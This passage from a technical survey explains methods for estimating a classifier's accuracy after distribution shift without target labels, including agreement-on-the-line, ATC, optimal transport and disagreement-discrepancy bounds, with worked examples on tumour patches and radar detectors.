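Miller and colleagues found that models with a source accuracy of about 95% on the tumour patches had target accuracies anywhere from 50% to 95% at the new hospital, so source accuracy was almost no help in predicting target accuracy. The agreement points were just as scattered, with an R² of 0.226. Hospital staff without labels would have seen that scatter and known not to rely on the line.

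A strong fit is weaker evidence than a poor one, because R² measures how closely the agreement points follow their own line, not whether accuracy follows the same line. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement had an R² of 0.996, but its slope differed from the accuracy slope by more than chance would explain. Agreement depends only on the inputs and the models, so if the new hospital's pathologists drew the boundary between tumour and normal tissue differently, the accuracies would change but every agreement point would stay where it was.

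Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) found something like this in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*. They trained models on three tasks, including the tumour patches and Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet) with fog as the shift. Disagreement followed a line on all three, but error did not show a clear line, especially on the tumour patches and Tiny ImageNet. They attribute this to changes in the relation between inputs and labels, which disagreement can't reflect. The check that correctly flagged the line as unreliable for ordinary networks on tumour data would not have flagged it for these models.

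### A theory of the agreement line

The models in that experiment are *random-features models*, two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while the second is trained. They are simple enough for exact analysis. In the theory, they predict a number instead of a class. Error is the average squared difference between prediction and label, and disagreement is the average squared difference between two models' predictions. The theory needs no probit transformation. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and the shift changes its spread in each direction. The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise.

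Lee, Moniri and colleagues then vary the width of the first layer and calculate source and target disagreement when the width, the number of examples and the input dimension are all very large. Whether a line appears depends on what the two models share:

| Difference between the two models | Relation of source and target disagreement |
|---|---|
| First-layer weights and training data | Exact line |
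| First-layer weights only | Exact line |
| Training data only | No line |

These results hold when the first layer has more units than there are training examples and training puts no penalty on large weights. The lines become approximate if there is a penalty, and they disappear if there are fewer units than examples.

The line is exact because only one term in the formula for disagreement changes with width. This term's target value is always the same multiple of its source value, and that multiple is the slope. Error follows a line with the same slope, which supports the finding of Baek and colleagues, but the intercept can differ. If it does, an estimate that uses the disagreement line's intercept will be wrong by the same amount for every model, however well the points fit.

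The theory is a limited explanation of the experiments, because it covers regression with models that differ only in width, while the experiments test classification with networks of many designs. It does show that the slopes can match for mathematical reasons, and that they need not match.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

A *foundation model* is a large model pretrained on broad data, which developers then adapt to a task with a short period of further training called fine-tuning. Copies fine-tuned from the same model might share nearly all their mistakes and so agree too often on target data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Bosch Center for AI, tests three ways of making the copies differ:

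- starting the *head*, the final layer that turns the model's features into an answer, from different random weights
- showing the copies the same training examples in a different order
- training each copy on a different random 10% of the examples

The table gives the error of ALine-D for each as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 10% means 6 points if the true accuracy is 60%. The image classifiers use CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and their captions, with only the head trained. The other tasks use the language models GPT-2 and OPT, with the whole model trained. In the question-answering tasks, the model is trained to mark answers in Wikipedia passages and tested on Amazon reviews or Reddit posts. The last task is to classify how two sentences are logically related.

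| Source of variation | CIFAR-10 with corruptions | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Different examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Random heads worked best on every task. With the other two sources of variation, agreement still followed a line, but the line was too close to the diagonal. The copies were less accurate on target data than on source data but agreed almost as often, so the estimates were too optimistic, which can happen even when R² is high.

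Random heads do not always work best. When the researchers trained only the head of GPT-2 on the sentence pairs, training on different examples gave a slightly lower error (5.3%) than random heads (5.9%). When they trained GPT-2 to write its answers instead of marking them in the passage, all three sources of variation produced matching lines. They suggest that having many more possible outputs makes the copies differ enough. The source of variation also did not matter for a ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

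It is not clear why the head matters so much. Different starting weights also have a special role in the random-features theory, but in that theory they determine the features, whereas copies of CLIP that differ only in the head share all their features. These copies are also linear classifiers, so matching lines are not unique to deep networks, although the earlier experiments had suggested they were. The features a linear classifier uses seem to matter too.

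Developers can also combine different foundation models. After fine-tuning, eleven language models, including versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, followed a single accuracy line, and the agreement between them followed the same line. On questions about Amazon reviews, ALine-D's estimates had an error of 3.6%, compared with 24.4% for ATC's. The results for images were more mixed. On ImageNetV2, for example, the error was 8.4% for ALine-D and 3.0% for ATC. The approach failed on versions of one language model that were saved during pretraining and not fine-tuned.

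The main comparison leaves out shifts on which agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less, as the method prescribes. ATC was more accurate than ALine-D on eleven of the twelve excluded shifts, which the paper reports separately. On CIFAR-100 images blurred as if by frosted glass, R² was 0.93, but ALine-D had an error of 66%, compared with 25% for ATC. A developer who uses R² as a check therefore has to set the threshold very high, since even 0.93, which would be an excellent fit in most fields, was too low here.

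### When accuracy slopes the wrong way

When the line has a positive slope, models that do better on source data also do better on target data. The opposite can happen when models use a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that helps on source data but does not hold elsewhere. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, most pictures of cows show pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a model may learn to call any animal on grass a cow.

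The agreement line can hide such a reversal completely. Suppose that the background indicates the right animal in 95% of source pictures but only 40% of target pictures, and that the animal's shape indicates it in 85% of both, independently of the background. Each classifier uses the background for a randomly chosen share of pictures and the shape for the rest. Two of these classifiers can disagree only where background and shape conflict, which is in 18.5% of source pictures and 57% of target pictures. Their target disagreement is therefore always about 3.1 times their source disagreement, which gives an exact line even without the probit transformation. Someone who assumed that error follows the same line would multiply each classifier's source error by 3.1 to estimate its target error.

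| Share of pictures judged by background | Source accuracy | Estimated target accuracy | True target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 54% | 85% |
| Half | 90% | 69% | 62.5% |
| All | 95% | 85% | 40% |

True accuracy also lies on a line, but that line slopes downwards, so the estimates rank the classifiers in reverse order. A developer who relied on the estimates would choose the worst classifier.

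Researchers disagree about how often real shifts look like this. Baek and colleagues acknowledge reports of negative and curved relations between source and target accuracy, but leave them for later study. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines how noisy data may contribute to such failures. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a theoretical argument that benchmarks should not show a strong positive relation when a non-causal pattern reverses on the target data, as the background does here.

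Researchers built many domain generalization benchmarks to test whether models withstand spurious correlations. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that if accuracy on a dataset follows a rising line, the dataset lacks the harmful shifts it should test. The line would then reflect which datasets researchers chose, and would be weak evidence about shifts in general.

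This criticism also applies to agreement-on-the-line, because the evidence that agreement and accuracy follow the same line comes largely from the same datasets. It does not make the estimates on those datasets less accurate. New test sets, fog and later satellite images are realistic shifts, and a developer who expects something similar has good reason to use the method. There is much less evidence that it works for a hospital that suspects its classifier relies on traces of a particular stain or scanner.

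An overall line can also hide failures within a single target dataset. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for groups of target examples on which the line does not hold. The method found groups, sometimes making up over half of the target data, on which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. For example, if one model is 10 points more accurate than another on half of the target patients and 4 points less accurate on the other half, it is 3 points more accurate overall, and this average does not show that the other model is better for the second group.

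OODSelect searches for such groups deliberately, so its success does not show how often the problem would affect a group that matters in practice, such as patients from one clinic. But the groups it finds can include over half of a dataset, so the problem is not limited to a few odd examples. The search also requires target labels, so a developer with only unlabelled data could not repeat it.

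## Can a model's own confidence predict its accuracy after a shift?

Several methods estimate a classifier's accuracy from the probabilities it gives with its predictions, so they don't need a second model for comparison. A hospital that buys a tumour classifier may not be able to train another, and even for a developer, as Garg and colleagues point out, comparing two training runs doubles the amount of training. On many mild shifts, the estimates are within a few percentage points of the true accuracy, but they tend to be far too high when the classifier makes many confident mistakes. Some newer methods reduce this problem by making an assumption about how common each class is in the target data.

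### Average confidence and difference of confidences

A classifier's *confidence* on an input is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. The simplest estimate of its accuracy after a shift, *average confidence*, is its mean confidence on the target inputs. This estimate is too high if the classifier becomes overconfident after the shift, as networks often do.

*Difference of confidences* (DoC) corrects for overconfidence on source data. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on source data, and its average confidence is 94% on source data and 85% on target data. Average confidence predicts a target accuracy of 85%. DoC subtracts the 9-point fall in confidence from the source accuracy and predicts 81%, which is right if the classifier is overconfident by the same 4 points on both distributions.

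Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested both methods in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), using 12 types of network trained on ImageNet. The target data included new test sets, video frames and sketches. Assuming no change in accuracy gave an average error of 23 points. The error was 9.2 points for average confidence and 7.2 for DoC. It fell to 5.0 for a version of DoC that uses labelled, artificially corrupted images to learn how far accuracy drops when confidence does. They also tried predicting accuracy from the distance between the source and target images' features. Fréchet distance, one such measure, was as accurate as DoC on unfamiliar corruptions but did worse than average confidence on the natural shifts.

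### Average thresholded confidence

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, counts low-scoring predictions instead of averaging probabilities. It needs a score that tends to be higher when the classifier is right. One option is the confidence itself. Another is the *negative entropy*, the sum of p × ln(p) over the classes' probabilities p, which is highest when one class has all the probability and lowest when the classes share it equally. With two classes, both scores put inputs in the same order and give the same estimate. The method has three steps:

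1. Measure the classifier's error on labelled source examples that it was not trained on.
2. Find the threshold t for which the fraction of these examples scoring below t equals that error.
3. Measure the fraction of target inputs that score below t, and use it as the estimated target error.

Suppose a tumour classifier gets 100 of 1,000 source patches wrong, an error of 10%. If its confidence is below 72% on exactly 100 of the 1,000 patches, ATC sets the threshold at 72%. At the new hospital, the classifier's confidence is below 72% on 230 of 1,000 patches, so ATC predicts an error of 23%, or an accuracy of 77%.

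The patches below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong. On the source data, it might be wrong on 60 of the 100 patches below the threshold and on 40 of the 900 above it. The 40 correct predictions below the threshold then balance the 40 mistakes above it. On any distribution:

estimated error − true error = (fraction right but below t) − (fraction wrong but above t)

The second step chooses a threshold that makes these two fractions equal on source data, and the method assumes that the same threshold also makes them equal on target data.

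If predictions on each side of the threshold stayed as reliable as before, the classifier would be wrong on 60% of the 230 patches below the threshold and 4.4% of the 770 above it, for an error of about 17%. ATC predicts 23% because it allows for some loss of reliability when more inputs fall below the threshold. This may partly explain why it is often more accurate than average confidence.

### Confident mistakes

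ATC fails if the shift causes mistakes that the classifier makes with confidence above the threshold. Suppose 500 of the new hospital's 1,000 patches contain tumour and 500 are normal. Of the normal patches, 300 have a dark stain that appeared only on tumour patches in the training data, and the classifier labels all 300 "tumour" with 99% confidence. The other 700 patches resemble the source data, so the classifier is wrong on 70 of them and its confidence is below the threshold on 70.

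ATC then estimates an accuracy of 93%, which is higher than at the original hospitals. The classifier is actually wrong on 370 patches, so its accuracy is 63%.

Real networks can also be confident and wrong. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs selected because they mislead ImageNet classifiers. The networks Guillory and colleagues tested lost an average of 87 points of accuracy on it. Average confidence was off by 47.6 points in predicting their accuracy, and even the version of DoC that learns from corrupted images was off by 38.9. Few target datasets are chosen to be misleading, but the result shows that a network's confidence may give little warning of a large drop in accuracy.

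### When the threshold still works

Garg and colleagues analyse a simple model in which ATC correctly predicts the classifier's accuracy even though the classifier relies on a spurious correlation. Each example has a signal that always indicates the right class, and a spurious feature that usually indicates it on source data but may not on target data.

For instance, let the signal be spread evenly between 1 and 11 for the positive class and between −11 and −1 for the negative class. The spurious feature is either 1 or −1. The classifier adds five times the spurious feature to the signal and predicts the sign of the total. The classifier is more confident the further the total is from zero.

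When the spurious feature agrees with the label, the total is at least 6 away from zero and the classifier is always right. When it disagrees, the total for a positive example is between −4 and 6. The classifier is then wrong if the signal is below 5, which happens 40% of the time. The total is within 2 of zero if the signal is between 3 and 7, which is also 40% of the time. The same rates hold for negative examples. With a threshold of 2, the share of examples whose total is within the threshold of zero therefore equals the error rate, however often the spurious feature disagrees with the label. If it disagrees in 10% of source examples, the source error is 4%, and if it disagrees in 70% of target examples, ATC correctly estimates a target error of 28%.

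When Garg and colleagues simulated their model, average confidence, DoC and disagreement between two runs all gave wrong estimates. ATC succeeds because the shift changes only how common the two groups of examples are, and the same threshold matches the error in each group. It can fail if the examples within a group change. For example, if the target signal is always within 6 of zero, the classifier is wrong on 80% of the examples where the spurious feature disagrees, but only 60% of them fall below the threshold. If the feature disagrees in 70% of all examples, the true error is 56% and ATC's estimate is 42%.

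### How accurate ATC was

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on corrupted images, new test sets and several WILDS datasets. They also used BREEDS, which combines ImageNet classes into broader ones to test a classifier on subpopulations that were not in its training data, such as other breeds of dog.

The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, with negative entropy as ATC's score. The results are for networks after *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant chosen to improve calibration on source data.

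| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement of two runs | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new test set | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Cell images | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Digits from other datasets | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
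| Objects, new subpopulations | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The paper's claim that ATC is two to four times as accurate as earlier methods is a rough summary. Compared with the best alternative in each case, ATC was about seven times as accurate on natural ImageNet shifts but hardly any better on cell images. Its accuracy also depends on its settings. On corrupted ImageNet images, ATC's estimates were off by 2.6 points without temperature scaling, and by 2.5 with temperature scaling and confidence as the score. A developer without target labels can't tell which version will work best.

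ATC was still the most accurate method on new subpopulations, but errors of 11 to 18 points are too large for many purposes. In a separate comparison on living things, Garg and colleagues fitted DoC to labelled shifts of familiar subpopulations before applying it to new ones. This reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, still more than the 10.2 points for ATC without that fitting.

### Confidence optimal transport

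In the stain example, the classifier's predictions contain evidence of errors that ATC doesn't use. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of each class among the 700 ordinary patches, it labels 770 of the 1,000 patches "tumour". Someone who knew that only 500 contained tumour could conclude that at least 270 predictions were wrong.

Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, call this gap between predicted and true class proportions *pseudo-label shift*. The true error can't be smaller than the gap. On corrupted CIFAR images, average confidence predicted accuracy less well when the gap was larger.

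Their method, *confidence optimal transport* (COT), gives every target input a label, with the restriction that the class proportions must equal those in the source data. The cost of a label is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave it. COT chooses the labels with the lowest total cost:

estimated error = lowest possible average of (1 − probability of the assigned label)

Without the restriction, every input would receive its predicted class, and the estimate would be 1 minus the average confidence. COT's error estimate is therefore never lower than the one from average confidence. A class that the classifier did not predict can't have a probability above ½, so each input with a changed label contributes at least ½ to the sum that COT averages. If the true class proportions are the same on source and target, COT's estimate is at least half the pseudo-label shift.

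In the stain example, suppose the classifier's average confidence on the 700 ordinary patches is 90%. Average confidence then gives an estimated error of 7.3% for the whole dataset. COT has to change 270 "tumour" labels to "normal", and it changes the least confident ones. If their average confidence is 85%, each change raises that patch's contribution to the estimated error from 0.15 to 0.85 on average, which adds 0.27 × 0.7, or 18.9 points. The resulting 26% estimate is still below the true error of 37%, but much closer than ATC's 7%. The estimate is little help in finding the misclassified patches, because COT mostly changes the labels of ordinary patches and leaves the confident mistakes alone.

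COT depends on the class proportions staying the same. At a hospital where 77% of patches really contained tumour, an accurate classifier could produce the same probabilities, and COT would again estimate an error of 26%. It can also miss mistakes that cancel out. If the classifier confidently mislabels 150 tumour patches and 150 normal ones, the predicted proportions don't change, and COT has no advantage over average confidence.

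*Confidence optimal transport with thresholding* (COTT) applies a threshold to COT's costs, as ATC does to confidence scores, because a few extreme costs can distort an average. It sets the threshold to match the source error, then estimates the target error as the fraction of target inputs whose costs reach that threshold. The table gives the mean absolute errors that Lu and colleagues reported, in percentage points, with ATC again using negative entropy.

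| Target data | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Objects, new subpopulations | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Tumour patches | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Cell images | 5.2 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Online comments | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

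COTT's biggest advantage is on large shifts, where average confidence and ATC often underestimate the error. On some of the object datasets, ATC estimated an error of about 10% when nearly every prediction was wrong. COTT did worst relative to the other methods on online comments, where it overestimated the error. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a change in class proportions.

*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023) introduced COT, described it as mostly heuristic, and tested it only on synthetic shifts. The later lower bound explains why COT is more cautious than average confidence, but it does not limit how far either method's estimate can be from the true error.

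### Measures of dispersity

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 measures based on a classifier's probabilities. Some use confidence and others use *dispersity*, which is how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. A classifier that predicts the same class for every input has low dispersity, even if its confidence is high.

The best measure overall, the *nuclear norm*, combines the two. It is a standard measure of a matrix's size, the sum of its singular values. Here the matrix contains the predicted probabilities, with a row for each input and a column for each class. After scaling, the result is 1 if every prediction is certain and the classes are equally common among the predictions. With ten classes, it is about 0.32 if the classifier always predicts one class with certainty, and 0.1 if it always gives every class the same probability.

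The table shows how well each measure tracked a fixed network's accuracy across many target datasets, as R² averaged over three to five networks. Class transport distance ignores confidence and measures how far the predicted classes are from being equally common.

| Datasets | ATC | Class transport distance | COT | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.902 | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Bird species | 0.761 | 0.970 | 0.956 | 0.989 |
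| ImageNet, ordinary corruptions | 0.859 | 0.931 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet, corruptions that simulate 3D effects | 0.985 | 0.875 | 0.964 | 0.975 |

Much of ATC's lower average comes from poor results on individual networks. On ordinary ImageNet corruptions, its R² was 0.409 for ConvNeXt and at least 0.958 for the other four networks.

These figures measure correlation, so they don't show how accurate the estimates would be. ATC estimates accuracy directly, but a nuclear norm of 0.8 does not mean an accuracy of 80%. To convert the norm into an accuracy, a developer has to fit a line relating the two across labelled datasets with various shifts. These datasets can be corrupted source images, since their labels are known. Deng and colleagues found that several real test sets lay close to a line fitted to corrupted images, but data from a new hospital might not.

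Dispersity is also misleading when the true classes are not equally common. Deng and colleagues made some classes rarer than others in corrupted ImageNet data. Measures that use only dispersity performed poorly at every level of imbalance. The nuclear norm and COT remained useful while the rarest class was at least 40% as common as the most common one, and became less reliable below that. This version of COT assumed equal class proportions. Average confidence and DoC tracked accuracy well throughout.

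The same study tested whether the measures could rank different models on one target dataset. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation. ATC and the nuclear norm both averaged about 0.94 on ImageNet shifts. On the tumour data, with 45 models, ATC's correlation was only 0.11, while the nuclear norm's was 0.77. ATC would therefore have been little help to a hospital choosing between classifiers. On wildlife photographs, where some species are much more common than others, a measure that uses only dispersity had a correlation of −0.42, so it tended to rank the better models lower.

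### A test on radar detectors

In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested similar methods on networks that detect objects at sea by radar. Waves also reflect radar signals, and these unwanted echoes, called clutter, change with the weather. The researchers used 71 recordings of about a minute each, made off the Chinese coast over three days in sea states 2 to 5. They trained eight networks, each on a different recording, and estimated each network's error on the other 70.

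Their two methods, POT and TPOT, use the same formulas as COT and COTT. The table gives *balanced* mean absolute errors in percentage points. To calculate these, Zang and colleagues grouped the results by true error and gave each group equal weight, so that the many recordings with low error would not outweigh large mistakes on the others. These figures are therefore not directly comparable with those in the earlier tables. The two-class task is to tell targets from clutter, and the other tasks also distinguish between types of target.

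| Number of classes | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | POT | TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 35.8 | 32.5 | 28.8 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 33.7 | 29.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 35.1 | 31.4 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

The confidence-based methods were worst on recordings where the detector did badly, and they missed many of the cases in which an operator would most need to retrain it. POT and TPOT were far more accurate, probably because unfamiliar clutter made the detectors predict some classes too often, a kind of failure that optimal transport can detect.

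Zang and colleagues assume that the proportions of targets and clutter stay about the same, and they do not test the effect of a change in those proportions. Their data may suit this assumption unusually well, since two of the four types of target were fixed steel buoys and another was a simulated target added to the recordings. In a busy shipping lane, the number of targets could change from hour to hour, and POT could count the extra ships as detector errors.

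## How does a critic trained to disagree give an error bound?

Estimates based on confidence or agreement can be far too optimistic, so the critic method searches for a bad case. It trains a critic to agree with the classifier on source data but disagree with it on target data. If the critic can do this on only a few target inputs, the classifier's target error is probably low. With an assumption about the true labels, this gives an upper bound on that error.

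### The classical bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded target error by how much disagreement rates can change between source and target. For a two-class task, take a set H of candidate classifiers and compare the source and target disagreement rates of every pair. The *H-delta-H divergence* (written HΔH) is twice the largest difference found. Let D be half of it:

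D = largest value of |target disagreement(A, B) − source disagreement(A, B)| over all pairs A, B in H

Let g be the candidate with the lowest sum of source and target error, and call that sum λ. Then every candidate f satisfies:

target error ≤ source error + D + λ

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. The target error of f is at most its target disagreement with g plus g's target error. That target disagreement is at most the source disagreement between f and g plus D. The source disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. If f has a source error of 7%, D is 10%, and g has errors of 1% on source and 3% on target, then f's target error is at most 7% + 1% + 10% + 3% = 21%.

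The bound holds for any type of shift, but it is hard to compute. Nobody can measure λ without target labels. Measuring D takes only unlabelled inputs, but involves searching over all pairs of candidates. For most useful sets, even finding the single candidate that best separates source from target inputs is computationally intractable.

The bound is also usually vacuous. Suppose every patch from the new hospital is stained darker than those from the original hospitals. One candidate labels every patch "normal", and another labels dark patches "tumour" and all others "normal". They agree on all source data but disagree on all target data, so D is 100%. This makes the bound vacuous for every classifier in the set, even though nobody would use either of these two candidates to detect tumours.

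Estimating D from a sample makes matters worse. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the theorem adds this term:

4 × √( (2v × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

Here v is the set's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its candidates can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on 999 features, v is 1,000. With 5,000 inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the term is about 7.7, but an error can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 60 million inputs from each distribution.

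### Proxy classifiers

Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, avoid the search over pairs by keeping the classifier of interest fixed. They compare it with a set of *check models*, which stand in for the missing labels. Two inequalities follow from the triangle inequality:

target error ≤ (largest target disagreement with a check model) + (lowest target error of any check model)

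|largest target disagreement − target error| ≤ (highest target error of any check model)

If the check models have target errors between 3% and 8%, and the largest disagreement is 30%, then the classifier's target error is between 22% and 33%. Adding check models can lower the last term of the first inequality but can also raise the largest disagreement, so the set should contain good models and few bad ones.

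Since the check models' target errors are unknown, Chuang and colleagues use the largest disagreement as an estimate. Their check models are *domain-invariant* classifiers, which have an encoder that turns each input into a list of numbers and a predictor that turns those numbers into a class. Training reduces the source error and makes the encoder's outputs similarly distributed for source and target inputs, in the hope that a predictor that works on source data will also work on target data. They then adjust the check model to disagree with the classifier on target inputs as much as possible while keeping the original training objective within a set limit.

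They tested the method on 12 shifts between sets of digits and 6 between sets of object photographs. For classifiers trained only on source data, the estimates were off by an average of 7.3 points on digits and 3.4 on objects. An approximation of the classical bound that left out λ and used only candidates with low source error was off by 45.0 and 28.1 points, mostly because it overestimated the error. Difference of confidences was off by 40.6 and 10.6 points.

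The estimates depend on check models that are accurate on the target data. A very flexible encoder can match the two distributions perfectly while pairing source tumours with target normal tissue, making the check model wrong on every target input. In one experiment with digits, the check models' target error was 19.8 points higher with a deeper encoder than with one of the best depth. The method can compare encoders by their disagreement with further check models, but these also need to be accurate on the target data.

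### Self-training ensembles

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, use several check models to identify individual mistakes:

1. Train the check models on the labelled source data.
2. Mark each target input on which their majority vote differs from the classifier's prediction.
3. Give the marked inputs the majority's label and retrain the check models, with a small weight on these new examples.
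4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then use the fraction of target inputs marked at the end as the estimated error.

Most of the experiments used five check models and five rounds. The method can work even when some check models are wrong on the same inputs as the classifier. If the check models' predictions vary enough on an unfamiliar input, most of them will still differ from the classifier's.

The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, over 59 pairs of training and test datasets. One version of the method starts the check models from different random weights. The other trains them to produce matching features on source and target data, as proxy classifiers do.

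| Datasets | Average confidence | Proxy classifiers | Ensemble, random starts | Ensemble, matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office objects | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Wildlife photographs | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Matching features helped on every group except the wildlife photographs. The proportions of species in those photographs differ between training and test data, so matching the overall distributions can pair up the wrong species. Choosing the better version therefore requires some knowledge of the shift.

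Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee under three conditions. The check models must rarely err where the classifier is right, mostly disagree with it on the marked inputs, and be either correct or diverse on the classifier's remaining mistakes. A developer needs target labels to verify the first and third conditions.

The guarantee can be loose even when the conditions roughly hold. In one test on digits, the check models were wrong on 3.39% of the inputs that the classifier got right, and any two of them disagreed on at least 26.58% of the mistakes they had trouble identifying. With these values, the theorem guarantees at best that the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth for a classifier that is 50% accurate. The estimates on digits were much closer than that in the experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee this accuracy.

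### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg returned to the aim of computing an upper bound. Their method, DIS², replaces the search over pairs with a search for one critic, and replaces λ with an assumption. The *disagreement discrepancy* of two classifiers is:

Δ(A, B) = (target disagreement of A and B) − (source disagreement of A and B)

It can be negative, if they disagree more on source data. Because a classifier's error is its disagreement rate with the true labels, the following holds for any classifier f:

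target error = source error + Δ(f, true labels)

For the tumour classifiers, the identity is 29.7% = 6.8% + 22.9%. It is true by definition and doesn't help by itself, since Δ(f, true labels) is the unknown rise in error. But we can measure Δ(f, critic) without target labels. If the critic's predictions were the true labels, Δ(f, critic) would be the rise in f's error. The method assumes that the real rise is at most Δ(f, critic).

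The assumption comes in two versions. In the first, the critic is the one with the largest discrepancy in a chosen set, such as all linear classifiers on a network's features:

Δ(f, true labels) ≤ Δ(f, best critic in the set)

This must be true if the true labelling rule is itself in the set. But finding the best critic is intractable, so the theorem uses a second version, about the critic that training actually finds:

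Δ(f, true labels) ≤ Δ(f, trained critic)

The second version is somewhat stronger, since a trained critic may be worse than the best one. The difference shrinks with more data and a better training objective. Both versions need to hold only for the classifier whose error the developer wants to bound.

### The theorem and its proof

After training the critic, the developer measures the source error and both disagreement rates on data held out from training. Let n_S be the number of held-out labelled source examples and n_T the number of held-out unlabelled target inputs. Under the second version of the assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ:

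target error ≤ (measured source error) + (measured discrepancy) + √( (4/n_S + 1/n_T) × ln(1/δ) / 2 )

The proof gives every held-out example a score. A target input scores 1 if the critic disagrees with the classifier and 0 otherwise. A source example scores 1 if the classifier is wrong, minus 1 if the critic disagrees with the classifier:

| Classifier on a source example | Critic agrees with it | Critic disagrees with it |
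|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 |

The average source score plus the average target score equals the measured source error plus the measured discrepancy. The expected value of this sum is the true source error plus the true value of Δ(f, trained critic). By assumption, this expected value is at least the target error.

It remains to limit how far the measured sum can fall below its expected value. Source scores range from −1 to 1, so each one can move the sum by up to 2/n_S, while each target score can move it by up to 1/n_T. The general form of Hoeffding's inequality adds up the squares of these ranges:

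n_S × (2/n_S)² + n_T × (1/n_T)² = 4/n_S + 1/n_T

The probability of a shortfall of t or more is at most exp(−2t² / (4/n_S + 1/n_T)). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the last term of the theorem.

The critic is already fixed when the developer measures its discrepancy, so the formula doesn't include the complexity of the set of critics. This avoids the very large sampling term in the classical bound.

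### A worked example

Suppose that a tumour classifier has a measured source error of 0.10, and that the critic disagrees with it on 0.05 of source patches and 0.35 of target patches. The measured discrepancy is 0.30. With 5,000 patches from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the sampling term is:

√( (4/5,000 + 1/5,000) × 4.605 / 2 ) = 0.048

The target error is therefore at most 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.048, or about 0.45, if the assumption holds.

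With only 68 target patches, the sampling term rises to 0.189 and the bound to about 0.59. Even an unlimited number of source patches would only lower the sampling term to 0.184. Some of Rosenfeld and Garg's test sets were this small, which explains why the bound was very loose on some shifts.

### How much the assumption does

The assumption is nearly the same statement as the bound. Adding the source error to both sides of Δ(f, true labels) ≤ Δ(f, trained critic) turns the left side into the target error and the right side into the bound without its sampling term. The theorem therefore proves only that the sampling term is large enough, and the rest of the bound is as reliable as the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg point out this equivalence and call their bounds "(almost) provable".

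Because of this equivalence, anyone who later obtains target labels can test the assumption. If the measured target error is so far below the sum of the source error and the discrepancy that sampling luck is very unlikely to explain the gap, the assumption almost certainly holds. In the worked example, a measured target error of 29.5% or less would establish the assumption, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

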